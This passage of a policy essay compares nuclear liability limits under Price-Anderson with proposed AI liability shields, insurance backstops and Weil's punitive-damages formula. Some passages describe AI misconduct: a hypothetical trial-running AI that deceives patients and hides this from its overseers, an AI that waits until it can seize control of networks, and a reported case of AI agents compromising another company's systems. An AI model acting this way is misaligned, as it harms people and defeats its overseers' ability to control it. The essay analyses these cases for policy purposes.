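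In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner who had spoken publicly about the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Executive orders Trump had signed the previous month directed the agency to cut its staff, approve reactors faster and rewrite many of its safety rules. They also directed the Department of Energy to create a separate route for companies to test new reactor designs.

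ProPublica obtained records of a meeting that Seth Cohen led that summer at the Idaho National Laboratory. Cohen, a lawyer, had entered government through the Department of Government Efficiency. He told the officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." When staff raised the danger of radiation near test sites, he said of one site in Utah that perhaps 70 people lived there. A staff member replied that there were lots of babies, and another joked that the residents had "been downwind before." In November Cohen became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy.

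A remark at one meeting does not prove that the NRC obeys the White House, and the people in Utah would live near an Energy Department test, not an NRC-licensed plant. But Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told ProPublica that the agency was no longer an independent regulator and that its safety culture was under threat. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, said that industry control of regulators had led directly to Fukushima and Chernobyl.

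The administration defends the changes by saying the country needs far more electricity, partly for AI data centers, and it wants to quadruple nuclear output. The White House told ProPublica that presidents appoint the commissioners and can dismiss them like any other appointee. It explained Hanson's removal by saying that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction." An Energy Department spokesperson said the department was committed to the highest safety standards for workers and communities. Brett Rampal of Veriten, an investment and consulting firm, said the NRC had been "frozen in time" and should work faster.

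This argument has some merit. A slow regulator can keep a safer plant from replacing a more dangerous one, and voters can hold a president responsible more easily than a group of commissioners. A few months after extending the liability limit, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which ordered the NRC to make licensing more efficient. But a president who wants to quadruple nuclear output has a strong interest in seeing reactors approved. If the same president can dismiss the officials who might refuse them, the arrangement begins to resemble the one Congress ended in 1974, in which a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

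ProPublica's reporting does not show that any existing plant has become more likely to melt down. Those plants have the same containment buildings as before, and the insurers and INPO still inspect them. But the effect of weaker regulation could stay hidden for a long time. If the yearly chance of a meltdown at each of 95 reactors doubled from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one meltdown over forty years would rise from about 17 percent to 32 percent. The most likely result in both cases is no meltdown, so the public could learn very little from a clean record about whether the danger had doubled.

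The limit remains legally valid whatever happens to the NRC, because the 1957 law and its renewals never made it depend on the quality of regulation. It is less clear whether the public acceptance behind the limit is still valid. A patient who agrees to an operation by an experienced surgeon has not necessarily agreed to the same operation by a student. Similarly, Congress accepted a danger it expected an independent commission to control. The acceptance seems strongest for the plants already running in 2024, which the NRC reviewed under the older arrangements. It is weakest for new designs that the agency may license with fewer experienced staff and under rules rewritten at the President's direction.

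Lawmakers had already recognized that reviews of the limit might need to keep pace with changes in safety. Guttman (2002), in *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization*, urged Congress to examine what had changed since 1988 before it renewed the law again. The 1974 bill went further and would have made Congress revisit the law, because it extended the authority to cover new plants by only five years. Its drafters regarded the insurance, the single court for claims and the emergency payments as permanent. Ford objected to a separate clause that let Congress cancel the extension without him. A short extension that needed an ordinary new law would have avoided that problem and kept the same protection for victims.

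## AI proposals that limit liability or provide a government backstop

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, a bill to shield AI developers from liability if they meet stated conditions. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI.

### What the Illinois bill would have protected

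The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) applied its liability shield to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to happen in one of two ways. Either an AI model caused or materially enabled it through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, such as breaking into a hospital's computers and shutting them down.

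The shield covered any developer that had trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. Only a few large companies build such models. The bill did not protect the businesses that use them.

A developer would lose the liability shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was only careless. To keep the shield, it would also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol would have to describe the developer's tests, the level of danger at which it would act, its safeguards and its computer security. The developer would choose all of these itself, could black out trade secrets, and would not need anyone's approval.

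These conditions had several gaps. The duty to follow the protocol applied only before release, so a developer that later stopped watching for misuse could apparently keep the shield unless a court found it reckless. A developer needed neither document for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models, even if the agency did not conclude that they were safe.

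The threshold also gave developers more protection when the harm was greater. A careless developer whose model did $900 million of damage would have faced ordinary liability for all of it, but would have owed nothing if the damage had reached $1.1 billion. In a case near the threshold, the developer would have had a reason to prove that the damage was greater than the victims claimed.

### The arguments and the bill's fate

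OpenAI told WIRED, a technology magazine, that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting AI to people and businesses. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports this statement and the objections. Anthropic, a rival developer, called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law does not usually require victims of highly dangerous activities to prove intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called near-total protection in return for such weak requirements "pretty indefensible."

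Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, an industry group, told the Illinois subcommittee in April that differing state AI laws are hard for smaller companies to follow. He was speaking generally, and his objection is weak against a bill that covered only companies with very expensive models.

In May OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints a report by the newsletter Transformer that quotes OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer. She told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the "liability safe harbor" and had backed the bill for its contribution to coordinated safety rules. She said some people had taken OpenAI's silence on the shield as an endorsement.

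This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The bill made publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report conditions for the shield, not separate duties, so without the shield a developer would have had no obligation to publish anything.

*SB3444* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's official record of the bill, shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the deadline for action, without a recorded vote. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. According to the Daily Herald, it covers models from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires independent audits and incident reports, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The law creates no new claim for injured people and leaves their existing claims unchanged, so, as the Legal Examiner points out, they still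 have to rely on existing law, such as negligence and product liability.

### How the shield differs from Price-Anderson

| | Price-Anderson, for a large reactor | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| What the industry pays | Damages up to about $16.3 billion | Nothing for a critical harm if the developer qualifies |
| Insurance | $500 million for each site | None required |
| Shared fund | Premiums from all owners after an accident | None |
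| Fault | Victims need not prove it after a severe release | The shield protects careless developers |
| Losses above the limit | The President must propose a plan and Congress must consider it | No provision |
| Permission to operate | A federal license | None required |

SB 3444 would have taken away victims' claim against the developer without requiring insurance, creating a fund or promising them any compensation. Price-Anderson also limits what people can collect after a very large accident, but it first arranges money for them.

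SB 3444 also did the opposite of channeling, which directs victims to a source of money. It would have shielded the defendant most likely to have money, the AI developer, and left victims to sue whoever else was responsible. If a terrorist had used a model to make a pathogen, victims' families could have sued the terrorist but not a developer shielded by the bill.

### The shield that disappeared from California's law

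California's SB 813 originally included a similar liability shield. The March 2025 version would have let private organizations chosen by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defense against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), pointed out that the defense would protect companies using a certified product as well as its developer. A taxi company could notice serious faults in its self-driving cars, send them out anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed.

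The committee also worried that competing for customers could tempt certifiers to lower their standards, and that the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already consider whether a company followed good industry standards, so a careful company did not need immunity.

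The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection, and by June 2026 it was gone. *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists no defense or presumption in the developer's favor in its summary of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026.

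| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed to in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but victims can offer evidence against this |
| Law signed in September 2026 | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to have an audit, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a developer liable. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), calls the exact meaning of the "relevant" clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause could also help victims, because if an auditor warned a developer about a danger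 and the developer released the model anyway, the audit would be strong evidence of carelessness.

### Trout's proposal: a limit with compulsory insurance

Trout has proposed a liability limit for AI that is much closer to Price-Anderson's. Under his 2024 proposal, frontier developers would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that "cause or easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. A law could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the use of weapons of mass destruction, or the people and infrastructure affected.

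Trout's definition includes near misses, which is an important difference from Price-Anderson. An event like Three Mile Island, which did not count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence under the Act, would probably count under Trout's definition. But someone would have to decide how close an AI failure had come to catastrophe, and Price-Anderson gives that kind of decision to an expert regulator.

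The developer's liability would have three features:

- **Strict:** victims would not have to prove carelessness, and the developer could not blame their conduct, except where they had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.
- **Exclusive:** the developer alone would be liable, which would reduce litigation and keep several insurers from having to cover the same disaster.
- **Limited:** a cap would fix the most that the developer could owe.

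Trout defends the cap on the grounds that insurers could not offer affordable cover for an unlimited loss, and he thinks AI's potential benefits justify keeping premiums affordable. He also expects that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make companies do less rather than take more care, but he gives no evidence about AI companies to support this. He argues that a cap does little harm if it is well above what a developer could pay, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth more than $200 billion. A cap at that level could therefore reduce what Alphabet's victims collect and weaken the company's incentive to be careful.

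Insurance would be compulsory, partly because developers could not pay for a catastrophe themselves. Trout also expects the developers that most underestimate the danger to be the most successful, since they will move fastest. A premium would make them pay now for a remote loss they would otherwise discount. Requiring every developer to buy insurance would also keep the riskiest from being the only customers.

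The market could not currently provide anything close to $200 billion of coverage. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. That is 0.15 percent of $200 billion. A shared fund like the nuclear one would also work less well with fewer members. If 95 reactors split $200 billion, each would owe $2.1 billion, but a hypothetical five AI developers would each owe $40 billion.

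For losses that private insurers cannot cover, Trout turns to the government. His companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that developers must buy indemnity from the government and pay a fee based on the risk they create. Suppose that private cover paid the first $200 billion and that a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster (the figures are invented). A fair fee would be

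$$\frac{\$1 \text{ trillion} - \$200 \text{ billion}}{1{,}000} = \$800 \text{ million a year}.$$

A developer that halved the chance of a catastrophe would save $400 million a year. Price-Anderson gives reactor owners no such incentive, because they pay nothing in advance for Congress's promise to consider losses above the limit.

The government would estimate the chance by surveying experts, including the developers' own. Developers would have a reason to give low numbers, so Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Under its assumptions, each expert does best by answering honestly if the others do too. But honest experts can still be wrong. If their estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the fair fee in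 the example ranges from $8 billion to $8 million.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and public money would match what developers contributed to the projects they found useful. The fees could therefore do some good as a tax on danger, even if a disaster left nobody for insurance to compensate.

### Why insurers are withdrawing and what CSIS proposes

In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Most businesses' existing policies do not mention AI and are generally thought to cover it, so many companies could lose this coverage when they renew.

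CSIS explains insurers' withdrawal from AI cover with the Berliner framework, nine criteria that insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk. Generative AI fails three of them outright because the largest possible loss is too big, insurers do not know how often losses will happen, and they cannot see which models a customer uses or how carefully it uses them. A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, but their policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million.

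Insurers also fear that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. An insurer can normally pay for one factory fire because its other customers' factories do not burn down the same day. It cannot count on this if many of its customers use the same AI model. CSIS compares the danger to terrorism or a pandemic.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered, Price-Anderson-style backstop for catastrophic AI losses that strike many policyholders together. It also cites the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act as a model. Under that 2002 law, the federal government pays part of insurers' losses after a very large attack. The backstop would be staged, and CSIS wants other measures to support it:

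- a national database of AI incidents, to give insurers the loss data they lack
- talks between federal and state officials before the new exclusions become standard
- licensed independent organizations that check companies' safety claims

CSIS says the other measures depend on the database. In 1957, by contrast, Congress fixed the liability limit first and hoped experience would later make reactors insurable. Collecting evidence before setting the terms is an improvement, although a catastrophe might happen before the backstop is ready.

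The evidence for a backstop is weaker than the number of insurance exclusions suggests. Most of the exclusions affect businesses that use AI, and their insurers are worried about ordinary lawsuits as well as disasters. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one such lawsuit. A federal promise to pay for catastrophes would not persuade an insurer to cover a bank's faulty loan software. CSIS is mainly concerned that a lack of insurance will slow AI adoption, much as supporters of the 1957 law worried that it would slow the development of reactors. Its proposal should therefore be assessed separately for what victims would gain.

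*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, makes a broader proposal for government-backed insurance, similar to Price-Anderson, for AI in fields such as health care and transportation. The plan includes a pricing model and government oversight, and aims to compensate victims while letting the technology develop. The article argues that insurers cannot price AI's unpredictable harms in the usual way. This is more convincing for rare disasters than for self-driving cars, which have enough small accidents for insurers to learn from. If the government also insured self-driving cars, it could pay for losses that private insurers would soon have been willing to cover.

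### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

Trout argues that AI now poses risks as large and uncertain as nuclear power did when it was new. AI today resembles nuclear power in 1957 in the size of the possible loss and the lack of claims records, but reactors and AI models differ in ways that affect whether a liability limit would work.

A reactor accident happens in one place, but copies of an AI model can run in many countries, so a single flaw could cause harm in all of them at once. Price-Anderson's fund relies on the operators of 94 undamaged reactors to help pay for the one that failed, but AI developers might all face claims at the same time if their models shared a weakness. It could also be hard to find out which model was responsible. Everyone would know which plant had released radiation, but the maker of a biological weapon might have used several companies' models, and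 making developers exclusively liable would not settle which of them should pay.

A developer can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, a form of control that a nuclear operator lacks once radioactive material has escaped. Switching the model off doesn't stop copies that others have stolen or that the developer has let them download.

The chance of an accident is also harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear reactors. By 1975, engineers could list the failures that might lead to a meltdown, such as a broken pipe followed by the loss of emergency cooling, and estimate the chance of each. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, and some AI disasters would involve people deliberately looking for weaknesses. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the Illinois subcommittee that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices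 trying to build biological weapons. Those disclosures identify one way a disaster could happen but don't show how likely it is.

Trout replies that insurers do not need a long record of claims, because they can study how an accident might happen, as nuclear insurers do, and inspect the companies they cover. The Brookhaven scientists could not estimate probabilities in 1957 either, and insurers responded to that uncertainty by offering only about $60 million per plant. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, which gives inspectors time to learn about it. AI developers replace their models far more often, so by the time an insurer has studied a model, its developer may have replaced it.

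The possible loss from AI may also have no useful upper bound. A reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material and can contaminate only a limited area, although the Brookhaven team refused to name a maximum loss. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control could kill people worldwide. A fund the size of Price-Anderson's would cover 1.6 percent of a $1 trillion loss and could compensate no one after human extinction. Trout accepts this, so he separates disasters that insurers could partly cover from those that only a government could cover.

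The most serious difference is that no federal agency licenses frontier AI models, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to let a reactor run. Some developers want a federal agency to have similar power over AI. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for the authority to block or reverse a model's release.

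Trout thinks insurers might control AI risks better than public institutions currently can, though he does not claim that insurance can replace regulation. He expects insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers did, and perhaps to lobby for stricter rules. The nuclear pool inspects plants and seems to judge them well, but it formed before Congress passed the 1957 law and has always worked alongside a regulator. So far, insurers have mostly excluded AI risks or sold small, competing policies.

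AI developers' need for protection is also less clear than the nuclear industry's was. Reactor companies told Congress that they would not build without a liability limit, so Congress could defend the limit as necessary for the plants to exist. OpenAI has kept developing models with only about $300 million of reported insurance cover, and it eventually disavowed the Illinois liability shield. A legislature that limited AI developers' liability in 2026 would reduce victims' claims for a danger that companies were already willing to create.

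### A bare shield and a funded backstop under the five tests

The first of the five tests of whether a legislature can accept a catastrophic risk for the public is whether its decision is informed. SB 3444 set a threshold for catastrophe but did not base it on an estimate of how likely one was. The bill would have given the public some information about each model's dangers, but the developer would have written it and chosen what to leave out. A backstop with risk-based fees would force the government to publish an estimate of the risk, and an honest estimate would show how much experts disagreed. Legislators would still know little about the risk, but they would know how uncertain the estimate was when they decided.

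Neither design fully meets the test of authority over the people exposed. Illinois legislators answer only to Illinois voters, and victims of an AI disaster could live anywhere. Congress represents many more of the potential victims, but not foreigners. A backstop could at least let foreign victims claim compensation on equal terms with Americans, as Price-Anderson does after an American accident.

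The public's chance to refuse the risk also differs between AI and nuclear power. Illinois in effect refused the liability shield, but the models it would have covered remained legal. A legislature that repeals a shield or lets a backstop expire still cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A staged, short-term backstop would make it easier to change policy than a limit lasting until 2065, if it did not protect existing models indefinitely.

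A liability shield with no compensation fund provides nothing for victims. A funded backstop does much better if the money is available soon after a disaster and the law specifies who pays once it runs out. A backstop that only reimburses insurers would do less, because it would not help people whose losses no policy covered.

Compulsory insurance could supply part of the independent check on safety. If developers could not release a model without insurance, an insurer could stop a dangerous release by refusing to cover it. A government that promised to indemnify every developer would take that power away unless it could also refuse cover. SB 3444 did not let anyone stop a release, and Trout's fee would make a dangerous model expensive without forbidding it. A funded backstop would therefore pass the last test only if the law also gave a regulator or insurer, independent of the developers,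 the authority to block a release.

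## AI proposals that increase liability or require insurance

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who objected to the Illinois liability shield, wants the law to increase AI developers' liability. He thinks they should pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because nobody could collect from them afterward. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate.

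### Charging for a disaster that has not happened

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil describes a gap in American law. People injured by an AI system usually have to prove that its developer was careless, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Not building or releasing the system does not count as a precaution. Weil would close this gap with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites off a neighbor's hand, however careful the owner was.

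The second gap is that some harms are too large to compensate through the courts, as Weil explained to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Human extinction would leave nobody alive to sue, and a lesser disaster might shut down the courts. Even if the courts kept working, a developer that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the deaths. Strict liability does not help in any of these cases.

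Weil's solution is to use smaller accidents that show a catastrophe could have happened. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some instead of telling its human overseers. Several become ill and sue. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the accident shows that it released a system that will deceive people to reach a goal. A more capable system with the same flaw might have done far more damage.

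Weil would add punitive damages for that larger danger. If training and releasing the system had carried a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. Filan mentions that U.S. agencies value a life at about $10 million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the developer would then owe $80 billion.

### The formula and a $100 billion award

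Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff should receive:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

Here $N$ is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that no court could make it pay for. $C_P$ is the plaintiff's loss, and $C_T$ is the total expected harm that courts could make the developer pay for. $E_P$ measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and $E_A$ is the average of that measure over all harms that courts could make the developer pay for.

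$E_P$ is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. A patient deceived by an AI system would therefore receive more than a cook who burned a meal because of a chatbot's bad recipe, even if their losses were equal.

Suppose that a model has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does $200 million of damage, and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion loss (the figures are invented). Suppose also that the accident is typical, so the last fraction equals 1. The uncollectible risk is

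$$N = \frac{\$10 \text{ trillion}}{10{,}000} = \$1 \text{ billion a year},$$

and the expected collectible harm is $200 million divided by 100, or $2 million a year. If the smaller accident happens, the punitive damages for all its victims together are

$$S = \$1 \text{ billion} \times \frac{\$200 \text{ million}}{\$2 \text{ million}} = \$100 \text{ billion}.$$

The developer would pay this about once in a hundred years. That averages $1 billion a year, the same as the expected annual loss from the catastrophe.

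Weil defines $C_T$ as expected harm, but later writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. On the second reading, $C_T$ would be $200 million and the award only $1 billion. The developer would then pay an average of $10 million a year for a risk that costs the world $1 billion a year, so only the first reading achieves Weil's aim.

The award must be larger when the smaller accidents are rarer:

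| Yearly chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages per accident | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 percent | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1 percent | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

A developer therefore could not reduce its expected punitive damages just by making small accidents less common. It would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe or, as Weil acknowledges, eliminate small accidents.

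### Who could pay?

Weil told Filan that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, although he assumed in his paper that insurers could cover up to $1 trillion. OpenAI's reported $300 million of coverage is far below either figure. A company as rich as Alphabet might survive a $100 billion judgment, but most AI developers probably would not.

Suppose the developer in the example could raise at most $50 billion, including its insurance. Ordinary strict liability would cost it and its insurer an average of about $7 million a year, with $2 million for the smaller accidents and $5 million for the small chance of losing the full $50 billion in the catastrophe. Weil's punitive damages would raise the total to about $505 million a year, which is about half the expected harm but about seventy times the cost under ordinary strict liability.

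However, the developer's limited assets would also change which precautions are worth buying. The table leaves out what the developer would lose in the catastrophe itself.

| Improvement | Yearly saving if the developer can pay any award | Yearly saving if it can pay at most $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the smaller accident | $1 million | $250 million |
| Halve the chance of the catastrophe | $500 million | Nothing |

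The incentives reverse because the developer has only $50 billion. Halving the risk of catastrophe would cut the award from $100 billion to $50 billion, but the developer would still lose everything it has. Halving the chance of the smaller accident would raise the award to $200 billion, but the developer would pay the same $50 billion half as often. It would therefore have a strong reason to prevent the accidents that reveal the risk of catastrophe, and almost no reason to reduce that risk. Weil's formula works as he intends only if the developer can pay most of the award.

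Insurance could help if insurers sold enough of it. A fair premium for the $100 billion award would be $1 billion a year. Investors would also have to keep $100 billion available, and paying them a 2 percent return (again an invented figure) would add $2 billion a year. A leading developer could perhaps afford the $3 billion total, but the policy would be ten times larger than the biggest ones Weil describes. Some states, including California and New York, generally forbid insurance against punitive damages, so legislatures would have to change that rule too.

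Weil would start by assuming that insurers can cover little and let developers prove otherwise. A developer that bought a $100 billion policy would face ordinary damages for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count toward punitive damages.

### Insurance before training and release

Weil would also require insurance. Before training an advanced system, a company would need liability coverage that increased with the dangerous capabilities it expected the system to have. Before releasing the system, it would need coverage based on the capabilities that tests had found. A company that could not find an affordable policy could not go ahead.

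Compulsory insurance would affect developers who underestimate the danger or expect no small accidents, because they would have to pay a premium before anything went wrong. It would also give the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in the developer's decision. Weil was still presenting strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance as a package in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

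Courts could adopt strict liability on their own, but only a legislature could require insurance. A legislature can also set rules in advance, while courts have to wait for a case. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the first U.S. jury verdict against Tesla over a crash involving its Autopilot. The verdict came in August 2025, six years after the crash, and AI developers replace their models many times in that period.

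### Punishment without blame

Under current law, courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil wants them to apply even to careful developers and to cover harm that never happened. He calls both changes "big asks" of the courts and thinks legislatures are more likely to make them. He argues that punitive damages already serve a second purpose, which is to deter conduct when compensation alone is too small to deter it.

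That purpose supports a large payment but does not justify calling it a punishment, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution has done nothing to deserve punishment. A legislature could avoid this problem by calling the payment a charge for risk.

The Constitution is a more serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards much larger than nine times the victim's loss would satisfy due process. The award in the example is 500 times the loss. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. A state legislature cannot waive either limit.

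A patient with a $200,000 injury from the $200 million accident would collect $100 million in punitive damages. Such a large award might tempt people to get hurt or to exaggerate a near miss. Some states already take part of a punitive award for public use, and a similar rule would reduce the temptation without lowering what the developer pays.

### Causation and accidents that never come

One company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may sell the product that hurts someone. Weil would let the victim sue all of them. In many states, a victim can collect the whole judgment from one responsible company, which can then seek contributions from the others. Weil also argues that many AI harms, unlike the effects of greenhouse gases, will be traceable to a particular system.

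Liability would still not cover some harms. If one company released a powerful model and its rivals cut their safety testing to catch up, the first company would have contributed to any resulting accidents. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that holding the first company liable for those accidents would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

He also concedes that his plan works poorly if small accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. An AI system that behaved well until it could seize control of important computer networks would give nobody a reason to sue in time. Deterrence depends on whether developers expect small accidents, because a developer that expects none will not fear the damages. Weil's main answer is compulsory insurance, but an insurer would also have to recognize a danger that had produced no accidents.

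Events in 2026 suggest that at least some dangers produce warnings. The law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed this to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks." The incident closely resembles Weil's clinical trial, because a system given a difficult goal broke the rules and caused harm that its developer could pay for. It is weaker evidence about the chance of an engineered pandemic, which might come without a smaller version first.

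A developer might also learn to hide the warnings by stopping a model from making embarrassing mistakes in public without fixing the flaw behind them. Weil acknowledges this danger and would give heavy weight to $E_P$, so that the largest awards are for accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Weil would have juries estimate what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have thought the risk was when the company trained or released the model. For each way a disaster could happen, experts would estimate the chance that the model was capable of causing it and the chance that it would do so if it could. If both chances were 1 percent and the disaster would cost $10 trillion, that one route would add

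$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times \$10 \text{ trillion} = \$1 \text{ billion}$$

to $N$. The total would be a minimum, because the experts would miss some routes.

Disagreement among the experts could greatly change the award. In the earlier example, an expert estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the yearly chance of catastrophe would imply punitive damages of $1 trillion, while an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would imply $10 billion.

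Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering. He thinks their estimates can vary widely as long as they are right on average, because a developer deciding whether to release a model cares about what it can expect to pay on average. This reasoning works for a developer that can pay any award. But suppose a developer has $50 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. The awards average $100 billion, but the developer pays an average of only $35 billion, because it can't pay most of the larger one. If the jury always awarded $100 billion, the developer would pay $50 billion. Random errors therefore weaken the developer's incentive to avoid harm, even when the jury is not biased.

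Jurors may also be biased, because they would see an injured person and a rich company and would know that the model had failed. Weil warns against giving the failure too much weight, since the developer did not know about it in advance. But he also told Filan that the way the model failed can show what the developer should have known.

### The case for keeping the fault requirement

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability. A court deciding a negligence case can consider benefits that the developer does not receive. If a model helped thousands of researchers develop medicines and one criminal misused it, strict liability could make the developer pay for the crime even though others received much of the benefit.

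Ramakrishnan would still make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, a plaintiff could bring the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Someone harmed by a hacking agent, for example, would not need to find a mistake in the developer's training records to reach a jury.

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection applies to liability of any kind. The public depends on AI developers to discover and report new dangers, but a test that finds one also gives future plaintiffs evidence, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage a company from running the test or publishing the result. Weil's standard includes information that the developer reasonably should have had, so ignorance would not be a complete defense. But if nobody ran the test, a jury would have to guess what it would have shown. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate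 and partly perverse, and that government or neutral experts must check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

Weil objects to relying on such rules alone, because the government does not yet know which precautions would make advanced AI safe and most of the expertise is inside the companies. He does not oppose the rules themselves, but he wants any regulatory law to preserve people's right to sue.

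### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue over defective AI products. Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill in the Senate in 2025 and summarize it in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* connects the bill to the suicides of at least two teenagers after conversations with chatbots. Treating AI as a product matters because, according to Haykel, American courts have usually classified software as a service, which product liability does not cover.

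In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. This model legislation would make frontier developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophes. A legislator would have to introduce it before it could become law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would extend the main federal law against hacking to AI agents. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes Murphy as saying that heads of AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison.

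| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute's model bill | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of fault | Defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous product | Strict liability | Operators: recklessness. Developers: no reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
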